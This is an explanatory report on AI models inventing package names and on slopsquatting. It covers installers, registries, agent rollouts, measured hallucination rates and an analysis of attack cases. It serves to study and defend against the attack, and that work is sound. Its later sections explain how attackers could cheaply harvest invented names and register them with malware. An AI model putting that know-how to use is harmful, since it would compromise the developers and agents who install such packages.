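# Invented package names and malicious registries: the risks when AI agents install software from public sources

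## How installing a package works, and where agents do it

Most programs rely on code that other people wrote and shared as packages. A package is a bundle of reusable code, published under a name, that anyone can install with one command. Registries are public services that store packages and serve them by name. Python's main registry, the Python Package Index (PyPI), hosted 627,810 packages when *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) surveyed it. JavaScript's main registry, npm, is larger.

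Language models that write code sometimes name packages that do not exist, an error researchers call package hallucination. Registries let almost anyone claim an unused name, so an attacker can publish malware under the invented one and wait for somebody to install it, a practice called slopsquatting. A programmer who types the install command by hand has at least a moment to notice something odd, but an AI agent that runs its own commands may install the package seconds after naming it, following the same steps as for a legitimate package.

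### From a name to files on disk

A Python programmer installs a package by typing "pip install" and the package's name. According to its documentation, pip, Python's standard installer, works in four stages. It reads what the user asked for, works out the full set of packages to install, builds those that need building, and puts the files in place.

When an install starts, usually only a name identifies the package. pip requests a list of the files available under that name from the registry. The install fails with an error if nobody has registered the name, and otherwise continues regardless of who registered it.

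pip then picks the newest stable version that fits the request. According to npm's documentation, the JavaScript installer, also called npm, responds to a bare package name by fetching the version tagged "latest", or the newest compatible one if that version does not suit the machine's copy of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Either installer will therefore normally fetch a version published an hour ago, unless the user asked for an older one or the project has a lockfile, a file that records the exact version of every package to install.

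The installer then looks for the package's dependencies, the other packages it needs. These have dependencies of their own, called transitive dependencies. Suppose a package needs A and B, and both of those need D. If A requires D 1.5 or later and B requires D 1.7 or later, pip must find a version of D that is at least 1.7, then read D's own list of dependencies, and so on. When requirements conflict, pip goes back and tries other versions. Mahon and colleagues found one package for cloud software with 49 dependencies nested over 22 levels, though a user types only one name to install it.

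### Names in code and names in the registry

The name used to install a package can differ from the name used to import it in code. For example, programmers install the Python image library Pillow under that name but import it with "import PIL". Package authors choose both names, and PyPI does not require them to match. A person or model that sees only the import line has to already know the package name, look it up, or guess it.

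Many people guess the name of the package they need. The machine-learning library scikit-learn is called "sklearn" in code, and PyPI also holds a separate, deprecated package named sklearn that exists only to direct people to scikit-learn. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, put its downloads at about 1.7 million in a single month of 2026. An unknown share of those came from automated systems, so the figure doesn't measure how many people made the mistake. It does show how much traffic a plausible wrong name can draw, and this traffic is harmless only because the name's owner has no malicious intent.

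JavaScript code usually imports a package by its registry name, but a project can also install a package under an alias. With an alias, too, the name in the code may lead to the wrong registry entry.

### When there is more than one index

By default, pip searches only PyPI. Companies often keep private packages on their own server, called an index, and tell pip about it with the option "--extra-index-url". pip then checks both PyPI and the private index, without giving either priority, and picks the best match by version number.

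Suppose a company uses pip's "--extra-index-url" option to search its own index as well as PyPI. If the company's index holds version 1.4 of an internal package and a stranger uploads version 9.0 to PyPI under the same name, the next employee to install the package without specifying a version gets the stranger's code. The maintainers of pip call this use of the option unsafe and call the problem dependency confusion. The "--index-url" option replaces PyPI instead of adding to it, which prevents the problem as long as the replacement index does not itself serve packages from PyPI.

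Bagmar and Saraf describe a real case in which a public package called torchtriton took the name of an internal dependency of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and copied login keys and environment variables from machines that ran the standard install. They also searched GitHub and found the extra-index option in more than 5,500 READMEs, the instruction files that accompany projects. They treat that count as an order-of-magnitude estimate because it includes copies of the same project. Still, the option is common enough that it does not look suspicious in a set of instructions.

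### Code that runs on the installing machine

Installing a Python package can run code written by the package's author, depending on the format. Authors upload packages in two main formats. A wheel is a ready-built archive, which pip unpacks. A source archive has to be built first, and to build it pip runs code that the author supplied, traditionally in a file called setup.py, with the permissions of whoever ran the command. Bagmar and Saraf write that "pip install" executes arbitrary code at install time, which is true of source archives. With a wheel, the author's code normally doesn't run until a program imports the package.

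JavaScript packages can carry install scripts, code that runs on the installing machine during installation. For years npm ran these scripts automatically for every dependency at every depth. GitHub, which owns npm, changed this in July 2026 with version 12 of the installer. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) reports that dependencies' scripts no longer run unless the project allows them. The block also covers packages that have no script of their own but that npm would otherwise compile during installation. pnpm, a rival installer, made the same change in January 2025, according to the blogger Stéphane Robert.

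Developers who need some of these scripts can approve them one package at a time in the project's configuration file. npm skips the rest and lists them when the install ends. Installs for the whole machine, and packages that npm fetches for a single run, have no such file, so they need a separate setting.

By default, npm version 12 also refuses dependencies hosted outside the registry, whether in a Git repository (Git is the standard tool for tracking changes to code) or at a plain web address. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a Git dependency could include a configuration file that replaced the Git program itself, and so run code even when the user had switched install scripts off.

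These changes matter less for an agent than they might seem to. An agent usually installs a package to use it, and the package's code runs as soon as the agent imports it in a script or test. An agent with a command line can also run the approval command itself, unless something in its environment forbids that.

### Who may publish, and what the registries check

On PyPI a publisher needs an account, a verified email address and two-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password. PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) adds to these a captcha and limits on the rate of activity, and PyPI now also rejects addresses that it identifies as disposable. The name must pass some tests too. PyPI's *Common questions* gives four main reasons for refusing one:

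- it clashes with a module of Python's standard library;
- it is too similar to the name of an existing package;
- the administrators have prohibited it;
- another user has registered it without publishing anything yet.

For example, the administrators have blocked the name "requirements.txt", because people who mistype a common install command would otherwise request a package with that name from the registry.

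npm has similar rules. Its *Upcoming change verified email required* introduced the email check for publishers of new packages. *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages* requires two-factor authentication or a special access token that bypasses it. GitHub expects to end direct publishing with such tokens around January 2027, after which a human must approve anything an automated system submits with one. npm's *New Package Moniker rules* describes comparing package names without punctuation, so nobody can publish reactnative because react-native exists.

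These checks concern the publisher's identity and the look of the name, and a new name unlike any existing one passes all the name checks. Neither registry requires a person to review the code before the first upload goes live. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, warn that a package's presence in a registry is no evidence that it is safe, and they could not establish whether the registries scan uploads for malicious code. PyPI's administrators can quarantine a suspicious package so that nobody can install it, but only after publication.

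A campaign in June 2025 gives a sense of how high the barrier to publishing is. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) reports that the campaign opened over 250 accounts and published over 1,500 packages; Cybersecurity News' *PyPI Bans Inbox.ru Domains Following Massive 1,500+ Fake Project Uploads* counts 740 uploads on one day. Many of the packages were named after commands, which, like import names, need not match the name of the package that provides them. PyPI removed the packages and at first suspected an attacker. PyPI's *inbox.ru Domain Prohibition Follow-up* (2025) explains that the security team of the company behind the email domain had registered the names to stop others from abusing them. The team's accounts and uploads had passed the same checks that an attacker would face.

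If an owner deletes a package from PyPI, any other user can take its name. PyPI never allows a file name to be reused, even after deletion, so a particular file of a particular version either stays the same or disappears.

### How many packages one install brings

Every dependency has its own publisher, so the number of dependencies roughly measures how many strangers an install relies on. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, resolved all the dependencies of 50 popular packages from each of ten registries. The npm packages averaged 83.7 dependencies and the PyPI packages 10.2.

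The npm figure overstates what arrives when somebody installs one package by name, because Arafat also counted development dependencies, the tools used to build and test a package. The standard deviation is 134.6, so a few very large dependency trees pull up the average. Arafat did not count maintainers, but Bagmar and Saraf cite an older estimate by Zimmermann and colleagues that an average npm install implicitly trusts 79 packages and 39 maintainers. An attacker who takes over any one of those maintainers' accounts can put code into everything that depends on that maintainer's packages.

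### Where agents install packages

Bagmar and Saraf describe a coding agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model that runs its commands and decides which need approval. The harness passes the model a task. The model answers with a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. In their tests, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, previewed each command and asked the user for approval. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, started with the flags that switch approval off, ran commands immediately.

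Companies that train and test models run the same loop many times, with nobody approving individual commands. Each attempt, or rollout, usually takes place in a container, an isolated set of files and processes that starts from a saved image and that the operator can discard afterwards. In a typical coding task, the container holds a software project with a known fault that the model has to repair. A script then runs the project's tests and turns the result into a score. The score goes into a benchmark result during testing and serves as a reward during training, when the training procedure adjusts the model to make whatever led to a high score more likely. The score does not depend on where the packages came from unless the designer adds a check for that.

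A container limits which files the installed code can reach, but it does not by itself cut off network access, which is a separate setting. An agent that installs packages during its work needs access to a registry, either the public one or a mirror, which is a server that stands in for it.

Dependencies can be installed in the container when the designer builds the image or during the rollout. When the image is built, a written recipe installs the operating system, the language and the packages the task needs, and every rollout starts from that saved image. A person chooses the package names and can inspect what was installed before any rollout starts. During a rollout, the model chooses the name, and often the version, and the installer downloads whatever the registry holds at that moment.

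Designers could in principle close the second route by putting everything into the image, and some do. Others leave it open, sometimes because installing is the task. Bagmar and Saraf gave each agent a freshly copied project and asked it to create a Python environment, install all the dependencies and check that the main module could be imported. They scored the installs by listing which packages had ended up in the environment and from which index, so preinstalling everything would have left nothing to measure. In open-ended tasks, such as building an application from a description, the designer cannot know in advance which libraries the model will choose. The work of preparing images can also be a reason, since a training set may span thousands of projects and each needs a working image. Designers may also want the agent to work as programmers do, with access to a registry.

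## Package hallucination: what counts as an invented name, and how often models produce one

When an agent installs packages during a rollout, the model supplies their names and sometimes invents one. A package hallucination is a reference in a model's output to a package that, at the time of the output, did not exist in the registry the install command would query. In *Package Hallucinations*, a short account of their research, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) likewise write of packages missing from the "default package repositories".

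The definition leaves out mistakes about packages that do exist. Sonatype, a company that monitors open-source software, found that 27.76% of AI recommendations for upgrading a dependency pointed to a version that did not exist (Techzine, *AI hallucinates in 28 percent of dependency upgrades*). Only the package's owner can publish the missing version, so a stranger gains nothing from the error.

### Hard cases

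Many names are neither plainly real nor plainly invented, and anyone who wants to count hallucinations has to decide what to do with them.

The most common difficulty is that Python import names need not match package names. A program that uses the image-processing package scikit-image correctly begins with "import skimage", where skimage is a module, a unit of code that a package supplies. The same name in an install command refers to a package, and if the registry has no package by that name, the model has hallucinated. Spracklen and colleagues avoided the problem by ignoring import lines. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reads import lines but does not count a name that appears only there if a published table links it to an existing package. If a model told the user to install the name even once, it stays on the list of suspected hallucinations. The table covers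 about 1,157 common import names, so he still counts some correct imports of rarer packages as hallucinations.

Churilov's exclusion covers only Python names, but JavaScript has a version of the same problem. Programmers who use Ember, a framework for building websites, correctly import modules under names such as @ember/service. These modules come with the framework's main package, ember-source, and npm has no separate package called @ember/service. Schipper (2026) points out in *Slopsquatting* that a model that writes this import is writing correct code. Four Ember names still count as inventions in Churilov's data. Some of those mentions may be real errors, because Churilov suspects that models also try to install such names. Attackers cannot register them, because npm reserves the "@ember/" prefix, or scope, for the organisation that owns it.

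Models also mistake commands for packages. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports that the security researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and that they repeatedly recommended "pip install huggingface-cli". That is the name of a command, and the right package is huggingface_hub, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*. PyPI had no package called huggingface-cli at the time, so the recommendation was a hallucination. Lanyado then published a harmless package under that name, so a model that gives the same advice today is still wrong but is no longer hallucinating in the sense defined here.

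A wrong package that exists also falls outside the definition. Someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs the package tabula-py, but a model may recommend tabula. When Schipper looked it up on PyPI in September 2026, tabula was an unrelated author's tool for formatting plain-text tables, last released in 2012. He found the same problem with haystack, which searches the memory of running programs. The well-known framework for building applications on language models is called haystack-ai. In such cases the install succeeds, and checking that the package exists does not catch the error.

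Some hallucinated names belong to real packages in another registry. Spracklen and colleagues collected 76,489 distinct names that models had invented when writing Python, and 6,705 (8.7%) matched real npm packages. These count as hallucinations because pip does not install from npm. Only 0.8% matched packages in eight other registries, including those for Rust, Ruby and R.

A name that had no package when the model wrote it is still a hallucination even if somebody registers it later. Churilov therefore compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer that mentioned it. He counted as hallucinations 25 names that models had invented in April 2026 and that somebody had registered by November. He removed 161 other names that were missing from an older list, because their packages already existed when the models named them.

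When npm removes malware, it puts its own placeholder under the name, so Churilov treats the package as existing and does not count it as a hallucination. PyPI leaves no placeholder, so by the definition a model that suggests the name after the removal has hallucinated, even if it learned the name from text written while the package was there. Churilov could not establish when the removed PyPI packages had first appeared, so he classed them as unknown and left them out of his rates. Across both registries, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had once held malware.

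### Sixteen models of 2023 and 2024

The first large measurement is now out of date, but most articles on the subject still quote it. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models, three commercial ones and 13 open ones that anyone can download and run. The commercial models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, were all from OpenAI. They published the study in August 2025 at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference on computer security, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award.

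The researchers needed questions that covered as much of everyday programming as possible. Half came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help. For the other half, they had a language model, Llama 2, turn the official description of each of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm into a request for code. Each model answered about 19,200 questions per language. Fourteen models answered in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only, which made 576,000 code samples.

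The team then had to find out which packages each sample needed, and they used three methods:

- They searched the answer for install commands, which appeared in about 7% of the output.
- They gave the code back to the model that had written it and asked which packages it required.
- They gave the model the original question and asked which packages would help to solve it.

Most of the names in the study therefore come from lists that the researchers requested, and few come from commands that a user could have pasted and run. For GPT-4 Turbo in Python, 1,381 of 76,313 names came from install commands. The error rate for names in install commands was 3.8% in Python, close to the model's overall rate, but 8.9% in JavaScript, more than double the overall rate.

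The models produced 2.23 million package names. The team compared them with lists of everything on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024 and found that 440,445 names, or 19.7%, were missing, including 205,474 distinct names. The average rate of missing names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B, a small open model from Meta, had the highest, 26% and 36%. Across models, the average was 15.8% in Python and 21.3% in JavaScript. The team call their figures a lower bound because someone might have registered some invented names before they drew up the lists, and those names would have counted as real.

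Their rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were nevertheless far below those that Lanyado had published earlier, which were 24.2% and 22.2%.

An attacker cares less about the overall rate than about whether the same name comes back. The team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% reappeared in all ten runs, 39% in none, and the remaining 18% in some. The team's 2025 article rounds the 43% to 45%, so both figures circulate. This test, like the others on model behaviour, used only Python and four of the models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B.

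Models invented package names more often at higher temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely next word. The OpenAI models' rates rose only slightly between temperatures 0 and 1 but sharply between 1 and 2, the maximum, where GPT-4 reached 8.9% and GPT-3.5 reached 31.8%. The open models allowed temperatures up to 5, and at the top of that range they produced more invented names than real ones. Most services run models at 0.7 to 1, so the figures at the highest settings are a poor guide to normal use.

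All 16 models also invented names more often in Python when the question concerned a topic or package that had become popular in 2023. One sentence in the paper reports the opposite, a 10% higher rate "for older data versus more recent data". This is almost certainly an error, because the paper's figure and summary both show the higher rate for recent topics.

### Blends, misspellings and pure inventions

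News articles often divide invented names into three kinds. According to Aikido, a security company, 38% are blends of two real names, 13% are misspellings and 51% are pure inventions. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, repeats these figures. The percentages add up to 102%, and the study they come from has no category for blends.

For each invented Python name, Spracklen and colleagues found the closest real one and counted the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The distance was one or two characters for 13.4% of the names, three to five for 37.9%, and six or more for 48.6%. They suggest that two names three to five characters apart probably share a root. The Decoder, a news site, is close to this finding when it writes that 38% of the names resembled real packages.

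Blends of real package names can be hard to recognise by edit distance. For example, react-codeshift combines two npm packages, react-codemod and jscodeshift, and a security researcher has since registered it. It is five edits from react-codemod and six from jscodeshift, so a slightly longer blend would be classed as a pure invention. A larger registry also tends to put invented names closer to real ones. In 2026, Churilov found that allowing two edits matched 81 of his 104 names to some registered package, and he concluded that the measure is not very informative at that threshold.

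The finding that most invented names are not near-misspellings is more reliable than the three-way split. It implies that the registries' similarity checks would not stop most invented names.

### Five models in 2026

The best recent figures come from Churilov, an independent researcher who repeated the 2024 measurement on newer models. Between 22 and 28 April 2026 he sent the same 39,969 prompts once to each of five models and collected 199,840 answers, with five missing. Version 4 of his paper, from November 2026, replaces all the numbers in the earlier versions.

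For version 4 he looked up every suspect name on the live registries. He used two different methods for each registry, repeated the whole check at least 12 hours later, and counted a name as absent only when every attempt found nothing. Before he checked any registry, he committed a plan with the definitions and rules to his own private repository, so readers cannot verify the date themselves.

He reports two rates. The rate per mention, which the 2024 study uses, is the share of all package references that are invented. The rate per answer is the share of answers that contain at least one invented name.

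| Model | Invented, per mention | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
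| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The two rates rank the models differently, mainly because of refusals, which here include answers with no usable code. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, so those answers could not contain an invented package. The differences per mention between Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini are not statistically significant.

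How often a user sees an invented package name depends more on the programming language than on the model. Between 3.85% and 5.88% of answers to Python questions contained an invented name, compared with 0.59% to 1.11% for JavaScript. In 2024, JavaScript had the higher rate.

Churilov's figures support the claim that models still invent package names, but they are not comparable enough with the 2024 figures to show a precise trend. He concludes that the best models of 2026 are about as good as the best of 2024, since the rates of all five new models fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the old commercial average of 5.2%. But the 3.59% covers only Python, and GPT-4 Turbo's rate over Python and JavaScript together is about 3.8%. All five new models have higher rates than GPT-4 Turbo in Python and lower rates in JavaScript. Churilov also took his names from install commands and import lines,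 while most names in the 2024 study came from lists that the researchers had asked for.

He also finds that open models have caught up, but his evidence is one model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger than the open models in the 2024 study. He says smaller open models may still have the old rates.

### Names that all five models invent

The five models in Churilov's data invented 2,282 distinct names, and all five invented 104 of them (88 for PyPI and 16 for npm). These shared names are less than 5% of the distinct names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or about 42%. A user who gets an invented name is therefore much more likely to get one of the shared names than their share of the list suggests.

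This is consistent with the 2024 study, in which 81% of distinct names were each produced by only one model. Most invented names are still specific to one model. On average, two of Churilov's models shared about 22% of their combined invented names. The most similar pair, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, shared 34%, while Haiku and Sonnet, both from the same company, shared only 18%.

Slightly more than half of the 104 shared names are one character away from a registered package. Four of the 104 are the Ember names, so at most 100 could lead to a bad install, and the registries block some of those.

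### Why versions 1 to 3 gave higher figures

Press reports still give rates of 4.62 to 6.10% and a list of 127 shared names, both from versions 1 to 3 of Churilov's paper. 張 repeats these figures in an October 2026 article, as does Mittelstand Cafe's *Paket-Halluzination*, a German business article that also warns that Churilov intended to check the names again. When he did, the count of invented mentions across all five models fell by a fifth, from 7,955 to 6,363.

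The largest part of the drop, 906 mentions, were import names of real packages. The models had written correct code, but the earlier versions had treated the import name as a package to install. Another 305 were strings that no registry would accept as a package name, for instance because they contained a space. A further 299 were names of packages that existed when the model mentioned them, but the earlier versions had missed them because they relied on fixed lists of package names that were already out of date when the models answered. The remaining 82 were mostly names whose history Churilov could not establish.

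The list of shared names changed for the same reasons and because of a counting mistake. The old list had 127 names, but the stored data behind it gave 139. Of the 35 names that Churilov removed, 26 had appeared only in correct import lines.

### Small models on a programmer's own machine

Many programmers run smaller models locally, and the rates for these are higher and less certain. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models and four languages. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39.2% of the package names it gave. Larger models of the same families had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower, but all still invented some names. Rates were highest for Rust and Ruby. A DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters invented 12.6% of its Python package names and 44.8% of its Rust package names.

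The 2024 study also tested DeepSeek models of these two sizes, but it found a rate of 13.6% in Python for the smaller one, against 35.6% here, and the smaller one invented names less often than the larger. According to *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of Rust packages, earlier studies consistently found that the rate depends on the model, its size and the language. The choice of prompts and the method of extracting names evidently matter as well. Published rates vary widely. Root.cz quotes a 2025 study, *Importing Phantoms* by Krishna and colleagues, that found rates from 0.22% to 46%.

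Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in August 2026. They wrote 300 one-line requests for Python code by hand and designed 105 of them to make the model more likely to invent something, such as by asking for the newest and most capable library for a task. Their software extracted the package names from each answer and looked them up on PyPI. If a package existed, a small classifier trained to tell real packages from doubtful ones checked its name and public details. If anything was flagged, the model tried again at a higher temperature, and if that failed too, a larger Llama model took over.

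They report that 179 of 823 package names (21.7%) were hallucinations. Only 89 (10.8%) were invented by the definition used here, meaning that PyPI had no package by that name. The other 90 were real packages that the classifier flagged as suspicious. Even the 10.8% is inflated, because of the choice of prompts and because the larger model was given only requests that the smaller one had already failed.

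Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the hallucinated names are already on PyPI as squats or low-quality lookalikes. Their list of flagged names gives reason to doubt this, because correct code could have raised many of the flags. The name flagged most often is pil, with 36 of the 90 flags, and "import PIL" is the correct way to import Pillow. Their software reads import lines and has a table that translates import names into package names, but it consults the table only if PyPI has nothing under the import name, and PyPI has an old package called pil. The same applies to faiss, tabula, haystack, skimage and camelot, which are also correct in import lines. Together with pil, they make up 54 of the 90 flags. Raj and Sahu do not report how many of these came from import lines and how many from install commands, and they acknowledge that they have not checked every flagged package.

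Their results varied by type of request. After one retry, Llama 3.1 8B gave a flagged name for none of the 20 data-engineering requests, but still did so for 73% of the 30 requests in the worst category, one of those designed to tempt the model into inventing a name. Each category has between 5 and 30 requests, so the individual percentages are unreliable, but the difference between routine and deliberately tempting requests is large. Ten requests asked for a made-up package by name. The model used the exact name for one, a similar name for three, and a real alternative for the other six.

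Raj and Sahu also describe how much the measured failure rate depends on extracting names properly. In an early version of their software, the model failed on 79% of requests. The software was mistaking ordinary words such as "and" or "github", and abbreviations that programmers give to modules, for package names. After they repaired the extraction and added the table of import names, the failure rate on a largely similar set of requests was 30%.

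### Why models invent names

A model without tools cannot check the registry while it writes. It generates package names, like any other text, from patterns in its training data, and a plausible name that nobody has used can fit those patterns as well as a real one. Spracklen and colleagues call the precise causes an open question, but their experiments narrow the possibilities.

Chance alone cannot explain the errors, because 43% of the invented names came back every time, and random slips would rarely repeat. The rate of invented names also rose slightly under settings that stop a model from choosing unlikely words. For many prompts, then, the invented name is the model's most likely answer, so limiting the model to likely words does not help.

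Deleted packages explain very few of the invented names, though the team had expected them to explain many. The team compiled a list of 12,871 PyPI packages that existed when the training data was collected but had since been deleted, and only 133 of them were among the 76,489 invented Python names.

Some models could tell afterwards that a name was invented. When asked whether a given name was a valid Python package, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek answered correctly more than 75% of the time, while CodeLlama called almost everything valid. This suggests that some models have information about which packages exist that they don't fully use when writing names, and prompts can try to draw on it. Models that used a wider range of packages also invented more names than those that kept to a small set of well-known ones.

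Churilov offers two explanations, neither of which he has tested, for the invented names that all models share. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its import name or an informal name, and models from different companies learn the same mistake because they train on much the same public text. Models may also extend a naming pattern too far, as with the Ember modules, whose names look exactly like those of npm packages. If he is right, a company that changes how it trains its own model will not remove the shared errors from other companies' models.

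He also suggests that Python is now worse than JavaScript because its package names follow several styles, with hyphens, underscores or dots, and often differ from their import names, which gives a model more ways to assemble a plausible wrong name. But Python's names were just as varied in 2024, when JavaScript was worse, so the explanation also depends on his assumption that models have since learned npm's conventions better. His method may also contribute to the gap. In JavaScript the import name is usually the package name, so import lines yield many correct references. In Python some correct imports count as errors, because his table of import names covers only the common ones. The gap remained after he removed the import names he could identify, so the method is unlikely to explain all of it.

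Churilov has no explanation for why Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the 2024 study, by contrast, smaller models tended to invent more names than larger ones of the same family. Earlier versions of his paper attributed Haiku's result partly to its having reasoned at length before answering, but he has withdrawn that explanation because his program never turned on extended reasoning for either model.

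### What the rates leave out

None of these rates were measured on agents that can search the web or query a registry before installing something. The 2024 study and Churilov's both tested models' answers to questions without tools, and Churilov explicitly excludes agents, reasoning that looking things up could eliminate the errors. Spracklen and colleagues write in their 2025 article that search and agents reduce hallucinations but do not eliminate them, and they give no rate for either.

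The only figures in this literature from agents' ordinary work come from a small sample, which Schipper calls an illustration and not a measurement. He went through the records of his own coding agents for August 2026 and found 121 install commands with 34 different package names. Only one name was missing from the registries, and it belonged to a tool he had written and linked to locally, so the agents had invented none. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the agents had invented 4% of the names, the expected number among 34 would have been between one and two, and finding none would not have been surprising.

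Another weakness is that Churilov reused the prompts from the 2024 study. They have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low. He did not test this with new prompts. The source of the questions also affects the result. In 2026, all five models made more errors on questions written by a language model than on questions from Stack Overflow, while in 2024, 15 of the 16 models did the opposite in Python.

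All five of Churilov's models were available by April 2026, and two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, are the smaller, cheaper models in their families. He ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money and did not use extended thinking with the Claude models. His hallucination rates therefore do not cover later models, or the same models when they reason at length.

Finally, his software recognises only some ways of installing a package. It reads the first name after "pip install" and ignores any others in the same command. It does not read requirements files, which list a project's packages for pip to install together, or commands for other installers such as pnpm, Yarn, uv and Poetry. An agent setting up a project can use any of these, and an invented name there would install in the same way.

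## Slopsquatting: when someone registers the invented name

In a slopsquatting attack, someone registers a package name that models tend to invent and uploads malware under it. The attacker doesn't need to contact the victims or the company that runs the model.

The word dates from April 2025. Nesbitt, who created Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source packages, recalls talking with Seth Larson, a developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, about registries' logs of requests for packages that do not exist. Anyone with these logs could see which invented names people were trying to install, and so which were most worth registering. When Nesbitt remarked that the practice needed a name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting", from "slop", a dismissive word for careless AI output. Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon, where it caught on. Lanyado had already described the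 attack in 2023.

### Six bad installs

Slopsquatting is one of several ways an install can fetch the wrong code. Six cases are worth distinguishing because a defence against one may not work against another.

| Case | Bad install | Is the requested name right? | Where the code comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An invented name nobody holds | No | Nowhere, because the install fails |
| 2 | An invented name an attacker holds | No | The attacker's package in the public registry |
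| 3 | A lookalike of a real name | No | The attacker's package in the public registry |
| 4 | A private name shadowed in public | Yes | A stranger's package in the public registry, in place of the company's own |
| 5 | A real package with a malicious new release | Yes | The real package's own entry in the registry |
| 6 | An install redirected to an attacker's index | Usually | A server that the attacker controls |

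If an attacker registers a package name that a model invented, the model's advice to install it goes from harmless to dangerous, even though the advice itself hasn't changed.

Case 3 is typosquatting. *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article by Durnas for Aikido, dates it on npm to at least 2017, when an attacker published crossenv to catch people who wanted the popular package cross-env. The victim of a typosquat misspells the name of a real package, whereas an invented name may not correspond to any existing package.

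Case 4 is dependency confusion, in which the installer finds the right name in two places and installs the package from the wrong one. Nesbitt gives the best-known instance, which the security researcher Alex Birsan described publicly in February 2021. Birsan got his code into more than 35 large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, by collecting the names of their internal packages from leaked files and error messages, then registering those names publicly with high version numbers. The companies paid him over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the fault.

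In case 5, the name and the registry entry are genuine, and only the newest version is malicious. In October 2021, an attacker took over the npm account behind ua-parser-js, a widely used package that identifies web browsers, and published three versions containing malware. Anyone who installed the latest version in the hours before the malicious versions were removed got the attacker's code, however carefully they had checked the name.

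Case 6 depends on where the installer looks for packages. A command, a configuration file or a package's dependency list can direct the installer to a server outside the registry. The PhantomRaven campaign, described below, used dependency lists.

These cases can overlap. Some invented names differ from a real package's name by a single letter, so a malicious package registered under one could count as case 2 or case 3, depending on whether a model or a programmer made the mistake. Nesbitt also suggests that slopsquatting and dependency confusion could merge. Models learn from public code, some of which contains private package names that companies published by accident. A model might later produce such a name, and an attacker who had registered it would reach employees of the company that uses it internally. Nesbitt calls this speculative and knows of no case.

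### Does the attack pay?

The argument that slopsquatting is worthwhile for attackers assumes that models repeat the names they invent, attackers can find those names easily, registering a name is free, and victims install packages without checking them. If all four assumptions hold, an attacker can wait for a rare mistake at no cost.

There is good evidence that models often invent the same package names when given the same prompt again. In the 2024 study, 43% of invented names came back every time the prompt was repeated, and Gooding (2025), in *The Rise of Slopsquatting*, an article for the security company Socket, adds that 58% came back more than once. Churilov sent each prompt only once, so we can't tell from his data whether newer models repeat themselves as often.

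An attacker also needs the name to come up when different people ask different questions, and invented names repeat less often in that case. The 104 names that all five models Churilov tested invented appeared about 26 times each, or once in roughly 7,700 answers. The other 2,178 invented names appeared fewer than twice each on average. A name tied to a popular question would come up more often in ordinary use, because his prompts cover many topics. Even so, most invented names would bring an attacker very few downloads, so the attack depends on finding the few that recur.

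Finding invented names is cheap. Churilov estimates that his sweep cost about $1,160 in fees to the model companies, or roughly 51 cents for each distinct invented name. The price depends heavily on the model. His 39,969 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $427, while the same number from DeepSeek V3.2 cost about $11. An attacker could also skip much of Churilov's checking, since trying a name that turns out to be taken costs nothing.

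Attackers can also find invented names without prompting a model. Nesbitt has heard people call the registries' logs of failed requests "toxic waste", because every entry is a name that somebody tried to install. An attacker who obtained these logs would have a better list than any amount of prompting could produce. Invented names also collect in public files, as two of the cases below show.

### What the registries' naming rules leave open

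Uploading a package to PyPI or npm is free, but the registries refuse some names, so attackers can't register every invented name. Before publishing his results, Churilov sent his list of shared names to PyPI's security team and Socket and asked which names an outsider could register.

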